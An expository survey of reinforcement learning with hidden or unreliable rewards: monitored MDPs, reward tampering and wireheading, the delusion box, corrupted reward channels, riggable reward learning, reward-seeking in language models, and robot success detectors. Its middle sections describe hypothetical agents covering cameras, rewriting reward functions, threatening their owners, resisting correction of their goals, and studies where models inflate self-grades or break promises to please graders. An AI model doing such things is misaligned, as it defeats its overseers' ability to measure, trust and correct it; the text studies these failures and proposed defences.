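A reward model can learn only from rewards that the agent has seen, so the agent has to look for them. Parisi and colleagues use a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right to show why this is difficult. The agent starts next to the small coin. It receives the reward for any coin it picks up, but it can see that reward only if it has first pressed a button that turns monitoring on. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step that monitoring is on.

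The best final policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, because seeing the reward does not increase it. But an agent that has never pressed the button cannot find out which coin is larger.

Optimism fails here. An agent that starts by assuming both coins are very valuable takes the left one, which is nearer, and sees $\bot$. In an ordinary MDP, it would see the small reward, lower its estimate, and go right. Here it gets no evidence against its estimate, so it takes the small coin every time, and pressing the button seems only to reduce its reward.

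Parisi and colleagues' solution is to separate exploration from reward altogether. At every step $t$, the agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, and computes

$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N_t}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of times it has tried that combination. If $\beta_t$ is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise it does what currently seems best. With a threshold of 1, an agent at step 10,000 goes exploring if there is anything it has tried nine times or fewer. At step 1,000,000 the figure is only 13, so exploration takes up less and less of its time.

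The agent learns a separate set of values for reaching each combination, using a reward it generates itself: 1 for reaching the combination and 0 for anything else. It can always compute this reward because it knows where it is and what it has just done. This internal reward leads the agent to the places where it can see the external one. Pressing the button is one of the combinations on its list, so the agent eventually presses it.

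The researchers tested the method on small simulated worlds in which a coin worth 1 competed with distracting coins worth 0.1. Some contained quicksand or toxic clouds, and in one, River Swim, a current pushed the agent back. They combined these worlds with five monitors:

- one that hid each non-zero reward half the time, at random;
- one that the agent could ask, for 0.2;
- one with a button, which cost 0.2 per step while on;
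- a group of experts, of whom only one, chosen at random, was available at any time;
- one that revealed rewards only after a correct sequence of costly actions.

They compared it with five other ways of exploring, including optimism, random exploration and a bonus for rarely visited states, and gave every agent a reward model. Across 100 runs per setting, only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every world and monitor. Pure optimism was the best strategy when rewards were always visible and the world was predictable, as theory predicts. Hiding half the rewards at random was enough to make the optimistic agent settle on poor policies.

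### Rewards that can never be seen

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. For example, a warehouse may have a corner that no camera or scanner covers. If two possible reward functions differ only in that corner and call for different behaviour, the agent can never learn from experience which one is true. Researchers call such a Mon-MDP *unsolvable*.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim for a *minimax-optimal* policy in these cases. This is the policy that would be best if every reward the agent can never see had the lowest possible value. In their example, going up leads to gold bars, going right to a snake, and going left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of going left, so a minimax-optimal agent acts as if it leads to a snake and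 takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

An agent that assumed the worst from the beginning would never look for rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent assumes the worst about every reward it has not yet seen. In an "observe" episode, it goes looking for those rewards, guided by a generous estimate of its chance of seeing one. After $n$ failed attempts, this estimate is

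$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

for some constant $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 3, the estimate is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on a reward that never appears. Observe episodes also become rarer as training goes on.

The researchers prove the first limit on how long an agent in a Mon-MDP can perform much worse than the minimax-optimal policy. The limit is inversely proportional to $\rho$, the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a monitor reveals a reward 5% of the time instead of always, the limit is 20 times as long.

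Their main test was a grid called Bottleneck, with gold bars worth 0.1, a chest worth 1, a snake worth −10, and several cells whose rewards the agent could never see. Over 30 runs, agents using the new method learned to reach the chest and avoid the unseen cells, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. Agents using Parisi's earlier method kept walking through the unseen cells, because their reward model started with random guesses about those cells and never received evidence to correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that starting the reward model with pessimistic guesses would solve this in the long run. The unseen cells were worth −10, so the pessimistic assumption happened to be true in this test.

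The new method did better than the earlier one in 43 of 48 combinations of worlds and monitors, and about equally well in the other five. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the 5% monitor worked, the agent needed 30% fewer steps on average. A robot that knew its supervisor's timetable could save time in the same way.

### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

Assuming the worst about the unseen corner is too cautious if the corner looks like the rest of the warehouse. A table of rewards treats all states as unrelated, but a neural network can apply what it has learned in one state to similar ones. A table would also be impractical in the plant-watering world, which has more than $10^{21}$ states.

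Mohammedalamen and Bowling placed four plants in each half of the room and let the robot see its rewards only in the left half. This problem is unsolvable by the definition above, and a strictly minimax-optimal robot would have reason to stay out of the right half. The robot with a neural reward model watered the plants about equally well on both sides.

They then added four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus costs 1, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different to its sensors. The researchers call this *overgeneralisation*, and measure it by comparing the model's average squared error on unseen rewards with its error on seen ones:

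$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{R} - r^E)^2 \mid \text{unseen}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{R} - r^E)^2 \mid \text{seen}\big]}$$

Without cacti, the ratio was 1.004, so the model was about as accurate on the right as on the left. With cacti, it was over 2 billion. Predicting 1 for an action worth −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the ratio is this large mainly because the model's error on the observed rewards was almost zero. An engineer who checked the model only against those rewards would have missed the errors on the rest.

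To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models, each from a different random starting point. The predictions of such models tend to differ mainly in unfamiliar cases. The robot repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved its policy using the one that predicted the least reward, or the average of the five that predicted the least.

In this test the robot could see its rewards for both plants and cacti in the left half, while the right half also contained plants of unfamiliar kinds. With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind 4.01 times per episode, more than the 3.28 times it watered ordinary plants on the left, though the 4.01 average is very uncertain (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02). The code for this plant was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, which may have made it look like an especially good plant. Both cautious policies cut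 this watering to about a fifth and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than before.

This kind of caution works only when the models disagree. If all 500 models were wrong about a new plant in the same way, the robot would water it even if it relied on the most pessimistic model. This robot had also seen the penalty for watering a cactus, an advantage the robot in the earlier cactus test lacked.

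### When the trainer is seldom there

These experiments all took place on simulated grids, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling list trials on real robots as future work. The agents also had reliable information about the environment's state, or at least the part in view. The parcel robot lacks such information, so its reward model, like its belief, must account for how the robot placed each parcel.

A robot whose trainer is present only during the first week has to ask all its questions in that week. It will use the answers for thousands of later deliveries, so even questions that take a lot of effort to answer are worth asking. The robot should use the week to try actions whose reward is uncertain. For example, it should leave a parcel on the rim of a bin while someone can still read the bin scanner, because a week of careful placements would give its reward models no data about the rim. The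 trainer should also vary the lighting, the packaging and the bins, since the robot will get no feedback later on conditions missing from that week. Once the trainer has gone, the robot has good reason to avoid actions on which its reward models disagree.

A trainer who comes back occasionally can notice that the task has changed, which a longer first week would not allow. The advice to ask for a while and then stop depends on the rewards staying the same. Suppose the warehouse reassigns bins A and B after every 20 parcels, with the same odds of 0.6 and 0.4, and tells the robot each time. By asking about the first parcel after each change, the robot loses 2 but gains 7.6 on average over the other 19. If the bins changed after every five parcels, it would gain only 1.6 by asking, so it would do better to use bin A and accept the mistakes.

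Between the trainer's visits, the robot can keep to familiar actions and save those it is unsure about for the next visit. Its log should mark unsupervised deliveries as unjudged rather than as earning zero reward. If the trainer always comes at ten in the morning, the reward model will learn only about mornings, so varying the time of the visits would teach it more.

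## When an agent can change what its reward sensors report

In the Mon-MDP experiments, the monitors always showed the agent either its true reward or nothing. The parcel robot's camera images can be wrong, and the robot's arm can reach the camera. If the robot tapes a photograph of a delivered parcel over the lens, every later image will show a successful delivery.

If a camera misreads one failure in ten whatever the robot does, engineers can measure that error rate and allow for it. The photograph changes the error rate. Using it is *reward tampering*, which means raising the reward signal by changing how reward is measured or computed, without doing the task. Leaving parcels on the rim is a borderline case, because the robot exploits a weakness the camera already had.

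*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines sensor tampering as pushing the relation between a sensor's readings and the task-relevant features of the world outside the range the designers intended. Some variation in this relation is normal, since a robot sees different things when it turns its head. The definition refers to the task because a camera with a photograph in front of it still works perfectly. It shows the photograph accurately, and only the relation between its readings and the parcels has changed.

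Tampering can take effort at first and bring in more reward later. Suppose that honest work earns the robot 0.74 per parcel from the camera's reports, and that taping up the photograph takes as long as three deliveries. In the time needed for $n$ deliveries, honest work earns $0.74n$ and tampering earns $n - 3$, so tampering earns more once $n$ reaches 12. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives general conditions under which manipulating the measurement earns more reward than doing the task, and reports that language models inflate their own grades when those grades determine their reward.

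### From the world to the reward signal

Research on POMDPs usually makes reward a function of the true state. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, point out that in the real world reward always depends on some observation of the state. They trace a chain with four links:

$$\text{state} \rightarrow \text{observation} \rightarrow \text{reward function} \rightarrow \text{reward signal}$$

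The designers intend the agent to earn reward by changing the state, for example by putting a parcel in a bin. But its actions may also reach the other links. Everitt and Hutter give hypothetical examples of each:

- *Observation.* A surveillance system that earns reward when it sees little crime short-circuits its cameras, so it sees none.
- *Reward function.* An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes an update of its own, which replaces the reward function with one that always pays the maximum.
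- *Reward signal.* A program that maintains a computer system notices that one value in memory always matches its reward. It raises that value far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it.

Overwriting the reward signal changes the reward only at that step, while changing the reward function can raise the reward at later steps too. Both are forms of *wireheading*, a name that comes from 1954 experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. The rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and did so until they forgot to eat and sleep. Software bugs can also make wireheading possible. In some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could in principle use to set its own score.

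Any link can also fail without interference from the agent. A self-driving car's GPS receiver might have a bug that reports that the car is at its destination when it is somewhere else. The agent can then learn to seek out the places where the error occurs.

### A program or a person as the judge

Everitt and Hutter compare a reward function that engineers program in advance with a person who supplies reward directly, for instance with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each arrangement leaves the same three links exposed, though in different places:

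| Link | Preprogrammed reward function | Person who supplies reward |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can alter the sensors that feed the program | The agent can alter what the person sees, for instance by planting flattering stories in their news feed |
| Judge | The agent can replace or edit the program | The agent can threaten, drug or mislead the person |
| Reward signal | The agent can overwrite a number in memory | The agent can press the button, for instance by banging its head against a wall if the button is on its head |

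When a person decides a robot's reward, the robot gains nothing by covering its own camera, because the person does not look through it. There is also no reward program that could contain a programmer's mistake. But the robot may still be able to coerce the person, even if the reward channel is secure. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a household robot's owner sends rewards through an encrypted channel, using a remote control that responds only to the owner's fingerprint. The robot seizes the owner's vinyl records and threatens to break one every time it gets less than the maximum reward.

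A reward program has the advantage that the agent can use a copy of it to evaluate plans in advance. When a person gives the reward, the agent can only infer that person's standard from past rewards, which may already be corrupt.

Everitt and Hutter therefore prefer a combination, in which a program computes the reward and a person keeps retraining it. If the parcel robot fools the program with a photograph, the person can label such images as failures. The program then stops rewarding them, so the robot has to find another trick or deliver parcels to earn reward. How well this works depends on how fast the program learns and how many tricks are available. Retraining also creates a new vulnerability, because the agent may be able to corrupt the training data. In their example, a program runs a city according to preferences that residents submit on a website. It discovers that it can submit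 preferences too, and soon uses them to approve everything it does.

### The delusion box

What would an agent do if it had complete control over its observations? Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with an imaginary device that they call the *delusion box*. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program $d_t$ to the box. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

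$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Initially the program passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four agents with unlimited computing power, which differ in what they try to maximise:

- The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises reward, which arrives as part of its observation. It programs the box to report the maximum reward at every step.
- The *goal-seeking agent* scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and scores more for reaching it sooner. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
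- The *prediction-seeking agent* scores whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can. It does not keep using the box, because observations that it wrote itself would tell it nothing about the world outside.

The reinforcement-learning agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it assigns this a probability $P$, and that honest work earns it $\bar r$ per step on average, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the maximum if there were no box. The agent therefore starts to use the box no later than when

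$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.74, the agent uses the box once it is 79% sure that there is one.

This agent replaces only the reward and can still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their whole observation, which blinds them to the world. The parcel robot would face the same problem if it used one camera for both steering and reward, because covering the lens would also hide the bins. Everitt and colleagues note that separate reward sensors remove this deterrent, so a second camera used only for reward would let the robot tamper with its reward and still see the bins. An engineer who adds one to make the robot's judgements more accurate may also make tampering easier.

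Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. An agent that already receives the maximum reward from the box can lose it only if something changes its code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

Most of these results are informal arguments, and no computer could run the agents they describe. The arguments show what follows from maximising each quantity without limit, but they do not establish whether training produces agents that do so.

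### The corrupted reward channel

An agent that sincerely tried to do its task might still be unable to tell which rewards to trust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this by adding a *corruption function* $C_s$ to an MDP. If $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward of state $s$, the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

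In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. $C_s$ turns every reward into 1 in the shower and may leave the reward unchanged elsewhere.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything about its world. They prove that if any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

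The proof pairs each world with a second one in which every state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, so a state worth 0.9 in the first is worth 0.1 in the second. The second world's rewards are corrupted so that the agent observes the same numbers in both. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The house robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false and bake cakes instead, but its observations fit equally well with a world in which the cake reward is false and the shower reward is real.

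This is unsurprising, as the researchers admit, because such broad assumptions leave no connection between observed and true reward. But the problem persists under much more favorable assumptions: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and high true rewards are common. In some such worlds, an agent still loses almost all the reward it could have earned, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. With ten risky states, the loss can reach 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. This happens because the robot can observe the shower's reward only while it is standing in the shower.

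The solution they propose is *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. A supervisor might later give a careful evaluation of what happened, for example, or the agent might watch an expert choose between places to go. Suppose that at most $q$ states corrupt the reports that the agent receives there, and that it can reach every state. It can then learn the true reward function if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

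- it can receive a report on that state's reward somewhere known to be safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built it;
- it can receive such reports in more than $2q$ states, so that the correct reports outnumber the false ones.

A house with two rooms shows the difference. Each room is truly worth 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts reports. With ordinary feedback, the robot observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom. Both reports may be true, but both rooms could also be worth 0 if the bathroom is corrupt, or 1 if the kitchen is. With decoupled feedback, the robot gets the same report in each room, that the kitchen is worth 0 and the bathroom 1. This report could be false only if both rooms were corrupt, which the robot can rule out, so it must be true.

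The parcel robot could get decoupled feedback by reading the bin scanners' log at its charging dock. A photograph over its lens would not affect the log. But if a supervisor always mistakes rim placements for deliveries, the robot will get the same wrong feedback wherever it goes, and a majority vote will give the same wrong answer. The theorem covers corruption that depends on where the agent is, and Everitt and colleagues say that a supervisor's systematic errors probably need different assumptions.

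When better feedback is not available, one proposal is for the agent to optimise less hard by adding some randomness to its choices. Suppose that 100 states report a high reward and two of these reports are false. An agent that always goes to the state with the highest reported reward may well end up in one of those two, while an agent that picks at random from the 100 has a 2% chance of landing in one. This helps only when truly good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

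### Judging imagined futures by the present reward function

Another defence changes what the agent maximises. An ordinary planner predicts the reward signals it will receive and adds them up. It could instead predict its future actions and observations, and score them with the reward function that it has now:

$$\sum_k \gamma^k r_k \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \sum_k \gamma^k \tilde R_t(ao_{1:k})$$

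Here $\tilde R_t$ is the reward function at the time of planning, and $ao_{1:k}$ is the predicted sequence of actions and observations up to step $k$. Everitt and Hutter call this idea *simulation optimization*. Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use it, in a 2007 design for agents that can rewrite their own code.

Suppose that the parcel robot compares three plans for its next ten parcels, and that its camera is accurate unless something covers it:

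| Plan | Predicted reward signals | Present function applied to predicted images | Present function applied to beliefs about the parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver carefully, with eight successes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the reward function to pay 1 every time, then stop working | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens, then stop working | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Rewriting the function no longer helps, because the robot chooses its plan using its present function, not the new one. Overwriting the reward signal fails for the same reason. But the photograph still works, because the present function evaluates images and the robot correctly predicts that it will receive ten images of a delivered parcel.

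The last column uses reward under a belief, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 as an answer to the delusion box. A robot that remembers taping up the photograph does not believe that the parcels have moved. Everitt and colleagues say this works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations at least sometimes reveal progress on the task. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the agent also needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. That is true of gross errors, but a robot could steer and grip well with a model that is wrong only about its reward camera.

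Everitt and colleagues also prove that a reward function could in principle avoid tampering if it were based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. It could give reward only as long as the agent had followed one particular policy that does the task. But a designer who could write down that policy would hardly need reinforcement learning.

Protecting the reward function from changes can also prevent a mistake in it from being corrected. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on special squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

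| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Adds up predicted reward signals | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function, and expects any change to that function to alter its later actions | Avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function, and plans as if it would control all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor uses the special squares, and ends up collecting diamonds |

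The agent that collects rocks would also resist a hacker who tried to change its reward function. Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that guards its reward function and one that lets them correct it. These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for example, an agent might change its own to persuade them that it would cooperate.

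This defence requires an agent that predicts the future and evaluates its predictions separately. Everitt and Hutter know of no way to give it to agents that have no explicit model of the world and learn directly which actions bring reward, such as a parcel robot trained by Q-learning.

### Steering what the reward function will become

An agent that learns its reward function from people can also make reward easier to earn by influencing what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor a reward of 1.

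If both parents would name the same career, the child can only discover their answer. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process *uninfluenceable*, because facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent's actions only reveal those facts. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. This process is *riggable*, because the agent's actions change which reward function it can expect to end up with.

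A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward function it might have. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career the child pursues. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

Removing this average effect is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for white winning and black winning, so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

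The researchers propose tying the reward function to something the agent cannot affect. In their example, the reward function is described on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function the envelope will contain in an hour can write the description itself, but it cannot change what someone wrote there an hour ago. The agent could also be told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still write its own message, but that message would not be evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

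They tested this in a small grid where an agent could visit either parent, or go to money or a stethoscope, which represented two careers. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The correct reward function was the one the mother would name. The ordinary learner adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and if it asked neither, it gave the careers equal weight. The *counterfactual* learner used only what the mother would have said.

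| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner, by its own reckoning | Ordinary learner, true reward | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knew the mother's answer but still went to ask her, because its reward function would change only when it heard her answer. In the second, it avoided both parents and went straight for the money. In the third, it asked the father because he was nearer, and was wrong whenever the parents disagreed.

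If one of a parcel robot's two supervisors counted parcels on the rim as delivered, the robot could likewise gain reward by choosing that supervisor. The counterfactual method would prevent this, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent using it may ignore a real correction that would not have occurred in the imagined world. It may also try to learn the correct reward function faster than people would like, for instance by interrogating them.

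### Do trained agents seek reward?

Most of the arguments above concern agents designed to maximise reward. Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have objected that reinforcement learning need not produce such agents. Their argument rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

The argument starts from the premise that reward during training strengthens whatever processing led to it, and that the trained policy need not contain any representation of reward. This is correct for methods that adjust a policy directly, so the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that a trained agent wants reward. The premise does not apply to an agent that plans by predicting its reward signal, such as Ring and Orseau's.

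The next premise is that the processing that leads to reward is mostly about the task. A robot rewarded for putting litter in a bin has just recognised and gripped the litter, so training strengthens those skills. If it has never pressed its own reward button, training has never strengthened button-pressing. But robots explore, and if one accidentally knocks its camera and receives reward, that is enough to start a habit of knocking it. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the camera out of the robot's reach. The premise is weaker still for language models, which are trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen their existing reasoning about graders.

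Supporters of the objection also note that selecting agents for high reward selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the goal in training is always red, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for their number of descendants, yet most people do not try to maximise that number. Reward-seeking is therefore not inevitable, but by the same reasoning it cannot be ruled out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model pursuing its grader's judgement and one pursuing the intended objective behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. If the grader makes exploitable mistakes, the model pursuing the grader's judgement can score higher, and training then favours it.

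Another premise relies on theorems that guarantee a learner will find the policy with the most reward. These theorems require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, which no physical robot could survive. That is a good reason not to apply them to a robot in a warehouse, but it is less reassuring for an agent in a simulator, where it can make millions of attempts and a fatal mistake does no lasting harm.

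Finally, an agent that already cares about its task may refuse to tamper because it foresees that pressing the reward button would train it to care more about the button and less about litter, so less litter would end up in the bin. People avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons. But this protection requires considerable foresight, which a simple parcel robot does not have. An agent with the wrong aim would also protect it just as firmly, like the one that avoided its user and went on collecting rocks.

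Recent experiments bear on the objection, but none settles it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of classic grid-world safety tests. Without any training on these tasks, the models earned high observed reward but did poorly on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap, because the models settled on strategies that brought high reward early and never discovered the safer ones. The results show that models exploit a flawed measure, but not that they have the reward signal itself as a goal.

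The study by Højmark and colleagues comes closer to testing motives. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed its grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's beliefs about its grader affected its behavior much more later in training. This tendency also rose on some coding tasks, though not equally on all of them.

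These results count against a strong form of the objection, that reinforcement learning hardly ever makes an agent care how its work will be judged. But following a grader's preferences is different from tampering with the grader, and the tests did not measure how often a model would tamper. Exploiting a flawed measure also does not always lead to worse behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two open-weight models on a large set of coding tasks whose scoring they could exploit, to find out what else they would learn. The models learned to exploit the scoring but did not become egregiously misaligned.

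Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several things such models might come to pursue, and that closely related goals are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues likewise distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Their measurements cannot distinguish the two, because both adapt their behaviour to what they believe a grader rewards while it is present. The first has no approval to seek if there is no grader, while the second has no reason to keep satisfying a grader that can no longer affect what it cares about.

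## Robots that judge their own success

A robot needs something to judge whether it has done its task, even if designers keep its arm away from its camera and lock the file that holds its reward function. In a laboratory, a person can watch each attempt and press a key. That is hard to arrange in a home or a warehouse, so researchers have tried to replace the person, first with sensors in grippers and legs, and more recently with models that interpret camera images.

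### Why a person cannot score every attempt

The most obvious obstacle to having people score a robot's attempts is time. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that made 456 attempts at tabletop tasks in six hours, or one every 47 seconds. Someone scoring them by hand could have done little else. When people do score robots, they keep the number of trials small. Researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, according to *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026). Over 20 trials, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time will often score 10 percentage points too high or too low, so a test of this size cannot reliably distinguish two similar policies.

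Even a robot that scored itself perfectly might still need a person nearby to reset the scene between attempts. After hanging up a mug, it cannot practise again until the mug is back on the table, and a failed attempt may leave the mug on the floor. Fang and colleagues point out that a robot able to restore any scene might already have much of the skill it is supposed to be learning.

The owner of a household robot may ask it to do a task that its engineers never planned for, in a kitchen they have never seen. Training in simulation doesn't help, because no one has simulated that kitchen or written a reward program for the task. The owner could probably judge the first few attempts, but would not want to judge the next five hundred.

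### Grippers and leg sensors as judges

Early work on robots that score their own attempts focused on grasping, because a successful grasp changes what the gripper measures. *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2016) had a robot attempt 50,000 grasps over 700 hours and used the gripper's force sensor to decide which ones had worked.

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts from a group of robot arms. After each attempt, a program checked how far the fingers had closed. If a gap of more than a centimetre remained, there was probably an object between them. This test misses thin objects, so the robot also tested the grasp by photographing the bin, opening its gripper above it, and taking a second picture. If the pictures differed, something had fallen in, which was evidence that the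 grasp had worked. Neither test could show whether the robot had picked up the object someone wanted.

Forward speed is a natural reward for a walking robot. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) measured it with motion capture, which uses fixed cameras to track the robot, so the robot could learn only where the cameras were installed. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) estimated speed from onboard sensors instead, and their four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, outdoors as well as indoors.

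Such an estimate combines two kinds of reading. An accelerometer measures changes in the body's speed, but its small errors add up over time. The joint sensors measure how fast each foot moves relative to the body. While a foot stays planted on the ground, the body must be moving forward as fast as the foot moves backward relative to it:

$$v_{\text{body}} = -v_{\text{foot}}$$

This rule fails if the foot slips. On ice, a robot could push its feet backward, stay in place, and still get a reading of forward motion from its legs. The accelerometer would correct some of the error, but a robot rewarded on this estimate could in principle learn to slip, while one rewarded on motion capture data would get no reward for slipping.

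### From labelled images to reward

Most tasks don't leave such a clear trace in a gripper or a leg. To tell whether a cable sits in its clip, engineers usually train a success detector on images. A well-known example is HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu, Jeffrey Wu and Sergey Levine present in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They built its detectors roughly as follows:

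1. A person moves the robot through the task by remote control and marks the images in which the task is complete. About 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure are typically enough, and about ten demonstrations supply them.
2. A neural network learns from these images to output $p(o)$, the probability that image $o$ shows a success.
3. Engineers choose a threshold $\tau$. The robot receives a reward of 1 when $p(o) \geq \tau$ and 0 otherwise.
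4. If the detector makes mistakes once the robot starts practising, people label more images and retrain it.

With these rewards, robots took one to two and a half hours to learn tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, and then succeeded almost every time. The detector scored each attempt in place of a person, but people still labelled its examples, demonstrated each task, and took over the controls during training when the robot got into difficulty.

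The detectors usually classified more than 95% of test images correctly, but their accuracy per attempt could be much lower because a detector that runs during an attempt judges many images. For example, if a detector checked ten images per second during failed attempts lasting ten seconds, and wrongly accepted 5% of images, each independently of the others, 99% of those attempts would contain at least one false success. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring images look alike, so real errors come in clusters.

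*VLAW* (2026) uses a model that answers "yes" or "no" to whether an attempt succeeded. The method counts an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds a preset threshold, and the paper reports that this substantially reduced false positives. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more real successes.

No threshold helps when the detector is confidently wrong, and a policy tends to find such cases. The detector learns from images that people chose, but the robot tries things that no person would demonstrate. Suppose every success in the labelled images shows an open gripper just above the cable clip. The detector may learn to recognise the gripper's position and ignore the cable. Sooner or later the robot opens its gripper above an empty clip and receives a reward. It then learns to ignore the cable too, much as the parcel robot learned to use the rim.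 As training continues, the detector misjudges a growing share of the images, so its accuracy on the original test images no longer reflects its performance.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Avi Singh and colleagues had the robot request the labels needed to correct its success detector. During training, the robot showed a person a tiny fraction of the images it encountered and asked whether each counted as success.

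### A detector for any task

A separate detector for every task still means a labelling session for every task. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, presents a detector meant to work across tasks. It takes a written instruction, ten images spread evenly over the attempt, and the last image from any other camera. A vision-language model then gives a score $z_1$ to the answer "true" and $z_0$ to "false". Leaving out two tiny correction terms, the probability of success is

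$$p = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T}}$$

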